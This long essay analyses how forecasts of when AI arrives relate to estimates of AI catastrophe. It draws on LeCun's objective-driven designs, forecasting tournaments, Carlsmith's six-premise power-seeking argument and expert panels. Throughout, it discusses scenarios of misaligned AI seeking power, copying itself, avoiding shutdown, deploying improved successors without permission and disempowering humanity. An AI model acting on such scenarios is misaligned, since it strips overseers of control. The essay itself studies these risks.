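In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that when asked in 2026 whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he replied "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. At the end of November, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026) reported his view that training on text alone will never produce human-level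 intelligence. Even if he is right about this, human-level AI could arrive sooner than he expects, because developers also train models on images and by trial and error.

LeCun's most important claim about control concerns a different kind of AI from language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he says systems should be safe "by design not by fine-tuning". AMI Labs likewise says it is building systems that are "controllable and safe". As LeCun and Manyika describe it, such a system would plan using a *world model*, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. People would give the system an objective, and it would search for the sequence of actions that the model predicts will best achieve that objective.

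Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel. One route takes 60 seconds, but the world model predicts that the robot will knock somebody over. Another takes 90 seconds and hurts nobody. If the objective assigns a penalty of 1 for each second and 1,000 for an injury, the routes' penalties are 1,060 and 90, so the robot takes the slower one. It can do this without having encountered the situation before. A language model's training, by contrast, can never cover all the questions people might ask, as LeCun points out.

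But the robot will avoid the injury only if its world model predicts it. Even a system that obeys its objective perfectly is safe only if the objective counts everything that matters, and a penalty for collisions is much easier to write than one for deceiving or manipulating people. LeCun has proposed building in drives, such as one that rewards a system when it perceives joy in nearby humans, but a clever enough system might drug people to make them look joyful. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes this proposal and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

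How much of LeCun's optimism would survive short timelines depends on which kind of AI arrived early. If an improved language model became dangerous in 2028, his forecast would be wrong, and his argument about fixed objectives wouldn't apply because the model wouldn't use his design. He would have to rely on fine-tuning, which he considers a worse way to make AI safe, and on sandboxes, which he says companies have designed badly. He calls the 2026 incidents "totally preventable", and he may be right, but someone would still have to prevent future incidents.

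If dangerous AI arrived in 2028 through LeCun's own design, the argument about fixed objectives would be as strong as it is now, but people would have had only a couple of years to find out whether they could write good objectives. His comparison with jets suggests that having more time matters, since aircraft became safe through decades of testing and accidents. So LeCun's claim about control doesn't logically depend on long timelines, although his confidence that people will implement that control safely may depend on their having time to practice.

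### Small steps instead of many years

Several of these optimists assume that progress will be gradual, though not necessarily slow. Pope and Belrose expect AI to remain controllable even when it is very capable, because each controllable generation can help control the next. Garriga-Alonso also expects people to use one aligned model to align its successor. He thinks progress will stay smooth because new models are expensive and improve fairly slowly during training. That reason would be weaker if automated research let a company make much better models without spending much more.

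The chain of AI generations, each keeping the next aligned, has to be very reliable. If each generation has a 99% chance of success, the chance that ten all succeed is about 90%. Keeping the overall risk to Pope and Belrose's 1% would require about 99.9% reliability at every step, even if nothing else could go wrong. A commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* adds that each generation has to be aligned, not merely contained. People might get useful work out of a contained system for years, and then it might turn on them when they gave it a task too hard for them to check.

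Each step also takes some time. If developers need three months to test each generation, ten generations take two and a half years. That is far less than Carla's forty years, but longer than if AI helped them get through all ten in one year, or about five weeks each. According to Transformer, Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time for this kind of trial and error before AGI.

A sudden jump would be worse than a fast series of small steps. Alexander worries that AI might go from an IQ of 90 to an IQ of 1,000 with little or no time at 200, which would leave people without slightly weaker systems to help them. This could happen on any timeline. Boris could reasonably keep his 1.25% for 2028 if AI gets there in ten small, well-tested steps. He should be more worried about 2070 if AI hardly improves until 2069 and then becomes dangerous in one jump.

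## How much of the disagreement about risk is about timing

Carla and Dmitri gave a conditional risk for each period, so we could easily calculate how much their dates contributed to their estimates. Real forecasters seldom give conditional risks. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 come closest, because researchers asked the same people when AI would become powerful and how likely it was to cause a disaster. Superforecasters and experts have since come closer to agreeing on when AGI will arrive, but these studies are still some of the best evidence about why the two groups disagreed about risk.

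### A gap of fourteen years

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, a researcher who worked with the institute on the results, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be both accurate and persuasive.

The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave 12%. Superforecasters also expected advanced AI to arrive later than the experts did, in 2060 rather than 2046.

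The cut-off effect alone can't explain the gap. A forecaster whose median date is 2060 gives advanced AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and no forecast can exceed 100%. So the experts' probability of arrival by 2100 can be at most twice the superforecasters', but their probability of catastrophe is 5.6 times as high. Earlier arrival also leaves more years before 2100 for something to go wrong, 54 instead of 40. If the risk builds up steadily, this explains another factor of 1.35 and leaves a factor of about 2.1 unexplained.

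The preparation effect could account for the rest if each of the fourteen extra years lowered the risk by about 5%, which is close to Carla's 6%. But this assumes the largest difference in arrival probabilities that the medians allow. If the superforecasters gave advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and the experts 90%, each year of preparation would have to lower the risk by about 9%. So the disagreement could have been entirely about timing only if the superforecasters expected preparation to work very well.

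There are reasons to doubt that different timelines explain the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about AI risk. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from other causes, including nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945. Part of the gap over AI therefore probably comes from how the two groups judge rare disasters in general, although the gap was much wider for AI. The groups also often agreed about AI in the short term. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Both forecasts were too late, but a five-year difference doesn't suggest completely different views about the speed of progress.

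Some people blamed the tournament for the lack of agreement. One participant had mostly forgotten that smart people still thought recent AI progress was hype, and was unprepared to argue with them. Another said their group barely argued at all. If they are right, the two groups might have agreed more after a proper debate.

### Eight weeks of debate

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and far more discussion. It chose eleven skeptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and eleven concerned participants whom it expected to give more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Every two weeks, each person had a call with a member of the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views, then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. The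 median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The debate made little difference. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Several participants changed their estimates because of outside events, such as governments' reactions to GPT-4. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg and Karger (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

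Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of the disagreement about risk between skeptics and concerned participants. The best short-term question the participants found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Yet for a typical pair with one member from each group, learning the answer would close only about 5% of their disagreement on average.

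Another question was whether, by 2030, an AI would write software that was better than itself at writing AI software, and deploy it without asking permission. Ash, a skeptic (Rosenberg and colleagues gave all participants aliases), thought there was a 10% chance of this. If it happened, Ash's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. Pascal, a concerned participant, thought it was 75% likely and would go from 9% to 10%. They disagreed a lot about whether it would happen, but neither would change their estimate of the risk much if it did.

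### From powerful AI to AI in charge

Both groups gave powerful AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Three of the eleven skeptics said this displacement would never happen.

The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long interval. An AI that beats people at 95% of cognitive tasks might still need them for the remaining 5%, much as self-driving cars have struggled with unusual situations. AI might also lack the robot bodies it would need to control physical resources. And people might decide not to use it, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely used, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

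These arguments are mostly about timing, but they are also about control. If people can decide not to use powerful AI, or if AI depends on human workers, people still have some power over it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument when they distinguish capability from power. A skeptic who says "AI won't take over before 2450" could mean that until then AI will be too weak or people will keep it in check.

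### Risk before and after 2100

One participant suggested a survey about longer periods and milder disasters. That survey produced the thousand-year forecasts mentioned earlier, which 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted. It covered a wide set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the typical country's well-being to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. (Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.) The table gives the median probability that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes in each period.

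| Period | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The concerned group placed about nine-tenths of its risk before 2100, while the skeptics placed about four-fifths of theirs after it. Over the thousand years, the skeptics put the risk at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. For this set of outcomes, much of the skeptics' apparent optimism came from counting only the risk before 2100. If they had expected the extra time to make AI safe, their total should have been much lower than the concerned group's.

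Half of the skeptics' risk comes after about 2200, at least a century later than the halfway point for the concerned group. As a rough calculation, suppose the skeptics would have put the risk at 40% if AI had become dangerous as early as the concerned group expected. If preparation then lowered the risk by 6% a year, as Carla believes, a century's delay would bring it down to less than 0.1%. The skeptics' estimate of 30% implies that preparation lowers the risk by only about 0.3% a year, or even less if they would have put the early risk below 40%.

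The yearly risk the skeptics assign also doesn't fall soon after the date by which they expect powerful AI. It averages about 0.10% before 2100, 0.12% in the next century and 0.02% after 2200. Someone who expected people to learn quickly from living with powerful AI would probably assign less risk to the 22nd century. The skeptics may expect preparation to lower the risk after 2200, but they might equally think that a civilization that survives until then was never in much danger from AI.

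Some of the skeptics' comments fit this interpretation. One skeptic, James, would have seen the risk very differently if the question had covered the next few centuries. James thought it would take a long time to develop superhuman AI, longer for it to become misaligned, and longer still for it to try to kill everyone. Another skeptic raised their estimate from 0.05% to 0.07%, partly because 77 years was a long time to forecast with certainty.

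The skeptics' answers about possible good news also suggest they were thinking about the end date. If investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median skeptic would lower their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.05%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is because slower development would make dangerous AI less likely to arrive by 2100. But if researchers found a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, the median skeptic wouldn't change their estimate, while the concerned group would cut theirs from 25% to 2%.

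That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted, and the skeptics had little trust in that group's experts. Some skeptics also listed progress in alignment and good guardrails among their reasons for low risk, and James compared people to an immune system that would respond when AI did something harmful. Long timelines and confidence that people will prepare and respond can both lower the same person's risk estimate.

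### Extinction and milder disasters

The end date explains much less of the disagreement about existential catastrophe. The next table starts with that outcome, then widens the definition of disaster, and extends the period only in the last row.

| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptics | Concerned group | Concerned estimate ÷ skeptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
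| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Widening the definition reduces the ratio from 167 to 4.6, and extending the period beyond 2100 then reduces it to 1.3. By this measure, the choice of outcome matters much more than the choice of date. In percentage points, though, widening the definition increases the gap from about 20 to 27, and extending the period then reduces it to 10.

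The skeptics thought AI might well do terrible harm this century but was very unlikely to kill everyone. Their 0.12% for existential catastrophe is about a sixtieth of their 7.6% for the wider set, whereas the concerned group's 20% is more than half of its 35%. If these proportions stayed the same over a thousand years, the skeptics would put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.5% and the concerned group would put it at about 23%, so the two groups would still be far apart.

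The proportions might change. Many skeptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard because people live in so many places. One gave the example of Iqaluit, a Canadian city of nearly 10,000 people that nobody can reach by road. But a technology that can't reach Iqaluit in 2090 might be able to by 2400. For another skeptic, Blake, the difficulty of killing everyone was partly a matter of timing. Blake thought people could probably build AI capable of creating extinction-level technology at some point, but probably not in the next 77 years.

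The survey of future centuries covered only the wider set of outcomes, so it doesn't show how many skeptics would agree with Blake. For outcomes before 2100, the two groups disagreed most about whether AI would kill everyone on purpose. The concerned group gave this a 12% chance and the skeptics about 0.02%. The skeptics doubted that AI would have a reason to do it, an argument that doesn't depend on the date. One compared it to people's attitude to cockroaches, which they kill in their homes but don't hunt to extinction.

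### What the medians can and can't show

With only eleven people in each group, one or two different participants could have moved the medians a lot. The institute chose the participants because their risk estimates were far apart, so the study can help explain what separates people at opposite ends of the debate, but it can't show how much of the disagreement among AI researchers or the public comes from different views about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues add that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

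The figures in a column may also come from different people. The skeptics' four medians for the different periods add up to about 110%, although each person's probabilities should add up to 100%. If three people each expected a 30% risk, but one placed it all before 2100, one in the next century and one after that, the median for every period would be 0%. The skeptics' yearly averages are therefore only a rough guide to what any of them thought.

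Individual estimates also varied widely within each group. At the end, the skeptics' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. The highest skeptic estimate was much closer to the lowest estimate in the concerned group than to the skeptics' median.

The same belief can affect both a person's timeline and their estimate of the danger. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which suggests that AI will take a long time to become dangerous and that people will have time to respond when it does. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that skeptics can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while worried people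 need a longer argument for why the future will be different. If Ana and Boris disagreed in this way, changing one person's timeline alone would be artificial.

### Whether explosive growth would be a bad sign

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, a question that comes closer to changing the dates alone. Growth that fast would probably mean that AI had become extremely capable. The median concerned participant gave it 43%, and the median skeptic gave it 2%. The highest answer from a skeptic was 11.2% and the lowest from a concerned participant was 15%, so the groups didn't overlap.

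People who thought explosive growth was likely also tended to think existential catastrophe was likely, with a correlation of 0.72 (1 is a perfect correlation). This seems to suggest that the groups disagreed about risk because they disagreed about the speed of AI progress.

But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how explosive growth would change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, ten said they would raise them, eight would lower them, and four wouldn't change them. Among the concerned participants, five would raise their estimates and six would lower them. Among the skeptics, five would raise theirs, two would lower them, and four wouldn't change them.

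Vincent, a participant in the concerned group, put the risk at 60% if explosive growth occurred and about 14% if it didn't, because such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella, also in the concerned group, put it at 1% with explosive growth and about 20% without. Stella had noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so explosive growth would show that people could control very capable systems. The split therefore came partly from the question's wording, but it also shows that fast progress can be evidence of successful control.

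Unlike the medians, these answers can show how much a skeptic's risk estimate depends on the chance of explosive growth. Ash, one of the two skeptics for whom the growth question mattered most, gave explosive growth a 2% chance and would raise the risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% if it happened. If Ash accepted the concerned group's 43% and changed nothing else, the estimate would rise only to about 0.27%. That is a large proportional increase, but it would close hardly any of the gap with the concerned group. Dean, the other skeptic, would become less worried if explosive growth happened.

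Timing matters more to the risk estimates of some concerned participants. If they accepted the skeptics' 2% probability of explosive growth, Vincent's estimate of existential catastrophe would fall from 30% to about 15%, and Stella's would rise from 10% to about 19%.

### Six steps to catastrophe

The third study breaks the risk into steps, so readers can see exactly where people disagree. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a report on whether AI that seeks power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, then asked superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities. They first worked alone, later debated the questions as a team, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023.

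The table gives their median answers and the running product, which is the probability that every premise up to that point is true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Super-forecasters | Running product | Carlsmith | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that plans and pursues goals | 80% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 90% | 72% | 80% | 52% |
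| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem attractive | 58% | 42% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 5% | 0.5% | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's final figure is about 25 times the superforecasters'. The first premise explains none of this gap, because the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive by 2070 (80% versus his 65%). If they had swapped estimates for this premise, his final figure would have risen from 5.1% to 6.3% and theirs would have fallen from 0.21% to 0.17%.

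The superforecasters were also more pessimistic about alignment. They gave the first three premises together twice the probability that Carlsmith did. With the fourth included, the combined probabilities were still fairly close, so both sides thought there was a substantial chance that misaligned AI would do over a trillion dollars of damage. They disagreed mainly about what would happen next. The fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of eight in the difference between their estimates. The sixth accounts for a factor of about 2.4, but Carlsmith considers it largely a philosophical question, since it is about whether a world run by AI would necessarily be a catastrophe.

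Multiplying medians exaggerates the gap. When the superforecasters judged the whole argument, they gave it a 1% chance of being true, about five times the product of their separate answers. The medians for different premises can come from different people, and forecasters may forget how much the earlier steps should change their view of the later ones. For example, in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people are probably worse at controlling it than anyone now expects. Carlsmith's 5% is only five times the superforecasters' direct estimate, but views about timing, as measured by the first premise, still don't help explain that difference.

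The date AI arrives could affect the later premises, because all six have to come true by 2070. AI that arrives in 2065 would have only five years to cause enormous damage and take over. The superforecasters separately gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. This is several times their 1% estimate for 2070, so the deadline may have lowered that estimate. The comparison is rough, since they gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half their figure for the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. But even 6% is low for a period that includes at least 130 years after AGI arrives, so most of their optimism must have come from something other than the deadline.

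### Time to stop a failure from spreading

The superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment might depend on time in another way. The estimate assumes that AI has already done over a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster might think people would then have months or years to shut down the systems responsible. If AI progressed so quickly that people had only days, the same forecaster might give a much higher figure.

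Carlsmith didn't find the arguments in the superforecasters' written reviews very persuasive. He thinks people often agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently, and that these differences are hard to argue about in writing. The comments in Rosenberg and colleagues' study also help explain superforecasters' views, since nine of its eleven skeptics were superforecasters.

Several skeptics' arguments assume that harm from AI will grow slowly enough for people to notice and stop it. James thought a harmful AI would prompt people to act, so a bad incident wouldn't by itself be a reason to expect something much worse. Hank said people would try to shut AI down if it behaved in increasingly harmful ways.

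Other arguments don't depend on a slow response. Some skeptics expected AI systems to police one another, which could work at machine speed if the defenders were good enough. Others thought deception and violence would be more trouble for an AI than they were worth. The argument about remote towns gives little reason to doubt that AI could disempower people, because the people of Iqaluit could survive and still lose any say over the future.

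Rosenberg and colleagues asked the skeptics how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In that scenario, people would have failed to stop the second disaster after seeing the first. The median skeptic gave it only a 0.2% chance, but would raise the risk of existential catastrophe this century from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened. This thirteenfold increase suggests that expecting people to correct failures was an important part of the skeptics' optimism. They must also have had other reasons, because they would still have thought humanity had almost a 99% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

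Suppose the superforecasters gave disempowerment 5% only because they expected there to be time to correct failures, and would otherwise have agreed with Carlsmith's 40%. The product of their six answers would then rise from 0.21% to 1.7%, which is eight times as high but only a third of Carlsmith's overall figure. Even on this generous assumption, timing wouldn't explain the whole disagreement.

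### Dates and risk among AI safety leaders

Another way to look for a connection between timelines and risk is to compare the views of people who already agree that AI is dangerous. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published.

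Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone used it to do so. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. That figure is close to the concerned group's 20% in 2023 but covers more outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad.

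Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. A respondent whose date was one standard deviation earlier than average would typically give a risk about six percentage points higher. If dates and risk were unrelated, a sample this size would still produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eighteen.

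The survey probably understates the connection among people in general. Everyone's date for a 50% chance of AGI was between 2027 and 2045, so the sample had no one like Ana, who doubts that dangerous AI will arrive this century. Similarly, height seems to matter less in basketball if you study only professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. The correlation of 0.72 in Rosenberg and colleagues' study probably overstates the connection, because they chose people only from the two ends of the debate, which tends to inflate a correlation.

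The invitations may also have narrowed the range of opinion. In a discussion of the results, one critic said attendees were chosen partly for agreeing with a particular group's ideas, and guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

When respondents expected AGI made a clearer difference to what they wanted to do. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned toward spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward spending less. The later group may have expected researchers to solve alignment in time without extra help. But they may also have thought that other dangers needed the money more, such as a small group using AI to seize power, which 73% of all respondents wanted the field to work on more.

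## Whether risk estimates rise when progress speeds up

People who expect AI soon differ in many other ways from people who expect it late, so comparing the two groups can't show how speed alone affects risk estimates. A better test is to ask the same people about both fast and slow progress, or to see how their estimates change when they come to expect a different pace.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In its ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe under a slow and a rapid scenario. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can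 match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Speed matters to these experts. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel gave the reason Carla would give, that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But most of the optimism remains even with less time, since the median expert gave humanity a 90% chance of getting through the century without an AI catastrophe even if AI overtakes the best humans by 2030.

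About half of the risk in the rapid scenario comes after 2050, two decades or more after AI has caught up with people, so the median expert doesn't seem to picture a takeover within months of that point. Experts also don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics and wars, so their answers give little support to wanting AI quickly for that reason. In the rapid scenario they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario they attribute roughly 30% of the total to AI, which also leaves about 5 points for other causes. These figures are approximate because they are differences between medians.

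### Less time or stronger AI

In the rapid scenario, there is less time to prepare, but AI is also stronger, more certain to arrive, and present for more of the century, so the fivefold increase doesn't show how much preparation time alone matters.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the panel's eighth wave, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Suppose that slow progress until 2030 would lower this to 70%, with arrival typically around 2055, and that the rapid scenario means AGI arrives by 2030. Raising the chance of arrival from 70% to 100% multiplies the risk by about 1.4. Being exposed to AGI for 70 years instead of 45 multiplies it by nearly 1.6 if the danger is spread evenly. That leaves a factor of about 2.25. If 25 extra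 years of preparation explain all of it, each year lowers the risk by about 3%, half of what Carla assumes.

The 70% and 2055 figures are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. With a 40% chance of arrival in the slow world, the leftover factor is only about 1.3. That factor also includes the effect of anything rapid progress would reveal about the technology, such as how easily AI can improve itself. The panel's answers are therefore compatible with a large preparation effect or almost none, although the written comments suggest that panelists thought preparation had some effect.

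The panelists disagreed about warning events, and some thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. In the same survey, the panelists estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. If it happened at all, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. If AI overtook people by 2030, it would quite probably do so before any warning of that size.

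That may be too pessimistic, because rapid progress would presumably make the accidents happen sooner too. Smaller incidents can also make people act, as the Hugging Face hack did.

### How slow the slow scenario is

The panel has used these scenarios since 2025, and critics have complained that the slow one is too fast to be called slow. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher, though not very quickly. One critic considered this close to AGI and objected that panelists who expected less had no option to choose. A survey author replied that panelists were choosing the *best match*, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

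Events have weakened the critic's objection in at least one field. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories. But Patel recounts that in the autumn of 2026, an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. The median expert's 2% therefore applies to a scenario that no longer describes mathematics, though it may still describe robots and factories.

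The critics had a better point about how likely each scenario is. In the panel's first wave, panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than giving the probability of each scenario. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Someone who was 51% sure that everyone would choose "rapid" had no obvious way to answer. The institute later reworded its report to clarify what these figures meant.

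If we treat them as probabilities anyway, the middle scenario gets the remaining 49%. Suppose its risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, between the other two. The overall risk is then about 5.3%. An expert who became much more confident of rapid progress, giving it 60%, the middle scenario 30% and slow progress 10%, would raise their estimate to 7.7%. An expert who became certain of rapid progress would raise it to 10%. Learning that progress is rapid would therefore only about double the estimate, much less than the fivefold difference between scenarios, because experts already gave rapid progress a fair chance.

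The panelists may also have imagined a rather mild version of rapid progress. Economists, employees of AI companies and other forecasters who considered a similar scenario expected it to raise annual US economic growth to only around 4%, from a median forecast of 2.5%. Apparently they thought very capable AI would spread slowly through the economy, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. If the panelists assumed the same, institutions would have some time to adapt even in the rapid scenario, and the 10% would be too low for a world where they had none.

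Very small figures like the 0.08% deserve extra caution. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

### Superforecasters now expect AGI as early as experts do

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In the panel's eighth wave (April 20 to May 11, 2026), they expected AGI three years earlier, in 2047 rather than 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

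Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, so their even-odds date without the assumption is around 2057. The definitions and the people also differ from those in the tournament, so a difference between the two sets of dates doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their mind.

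There is better evidence that superforecasters have changed their views in a question that 264 experts and superforecasters answered twice, nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed more than half of the gap between the two groups.

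If the old disagreement about risk had mostly been about dates, it should have shrunk too. We can't tell whether it did, because the institute's account of the ninth wave gives no superforecaster medians for an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' median for a smaller event, one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, was 70%, slightly above the experts' 62%. But in 2022 the two groups disagreed more about worse disasters, so agreement about an event with 50 deaths is weak evidence of agreement about one that kills a tenth of humanity.

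Superforecasters no longer give later dates for AI progress than experts do, but so far they remain more optimistic in one respect. About 70% of them expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100, almost exactly what the panel's experts now give for slow progress. The tournament's experts gave 5% and 12%, close to the panel's answers for rapid progress. These similarities don't show that the two groups in 2022 were imagining different speeds, because neither group was told to assume a speed and the panel's experts aren't the same people. A panel expert who weighed the scenarios as above would give about 5%, less than half of the 12% that the tournament's experts gave, although AI had advanced a great deal in the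 four years between.

### Earlier dates and the same risk

AI Impacts has surveyed far more people than were on the panel. Its surveys covered 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had published at leading machine-learning conferences. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

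The median risk estimates were the same in both surveys. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad (e.g. human extinction). The median answer to a separate question, about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment because people couldn't control AI, was 10%.

These questions had no end date, so the cut-off effect didn't apply. An earlier arrival could raise the estimates only by leaving less time to prepare or by changing what researchers thought of the technology. If they had believed in Carla's 6% a year, losing thirteen years would have raised the 5% estimate to about 11%.

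Most researchers may not connect risk with time, or they may have lost confidence in preparation but gained some from seeing that ChatGPT mostly does what people ask. The surveys also had different respondents, and people who are unsure of a small probability tend to answer 5% or 10%, so the median can stay on a round number while many individual answers change. Still, if the belief that short timelines make AI much more dangerous was common, it should have shown up somewhere in these results.

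### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Some prominent researchers became much more worried when their timelines shortened. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." Two days after the article appeared, he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

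Hinton's main reason for worry, however, was how digital systems learn, rather than the shortage of time. He had spent years trying to build computers that learned more like brains, and had come to suspect that digital systems already learned in a better way. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it all, which people can't do. This makes superhuman AI likely to arrive sooner and makes it a more formidable opponent, so it contributed to both his earlier dates and his greater fear. "How do we survive that?" he asked in MIT Technology Review, about systems much more intelligent than people. A thirty-year delay wouldn't have removed that worry, though he might have felt less urgency about it.

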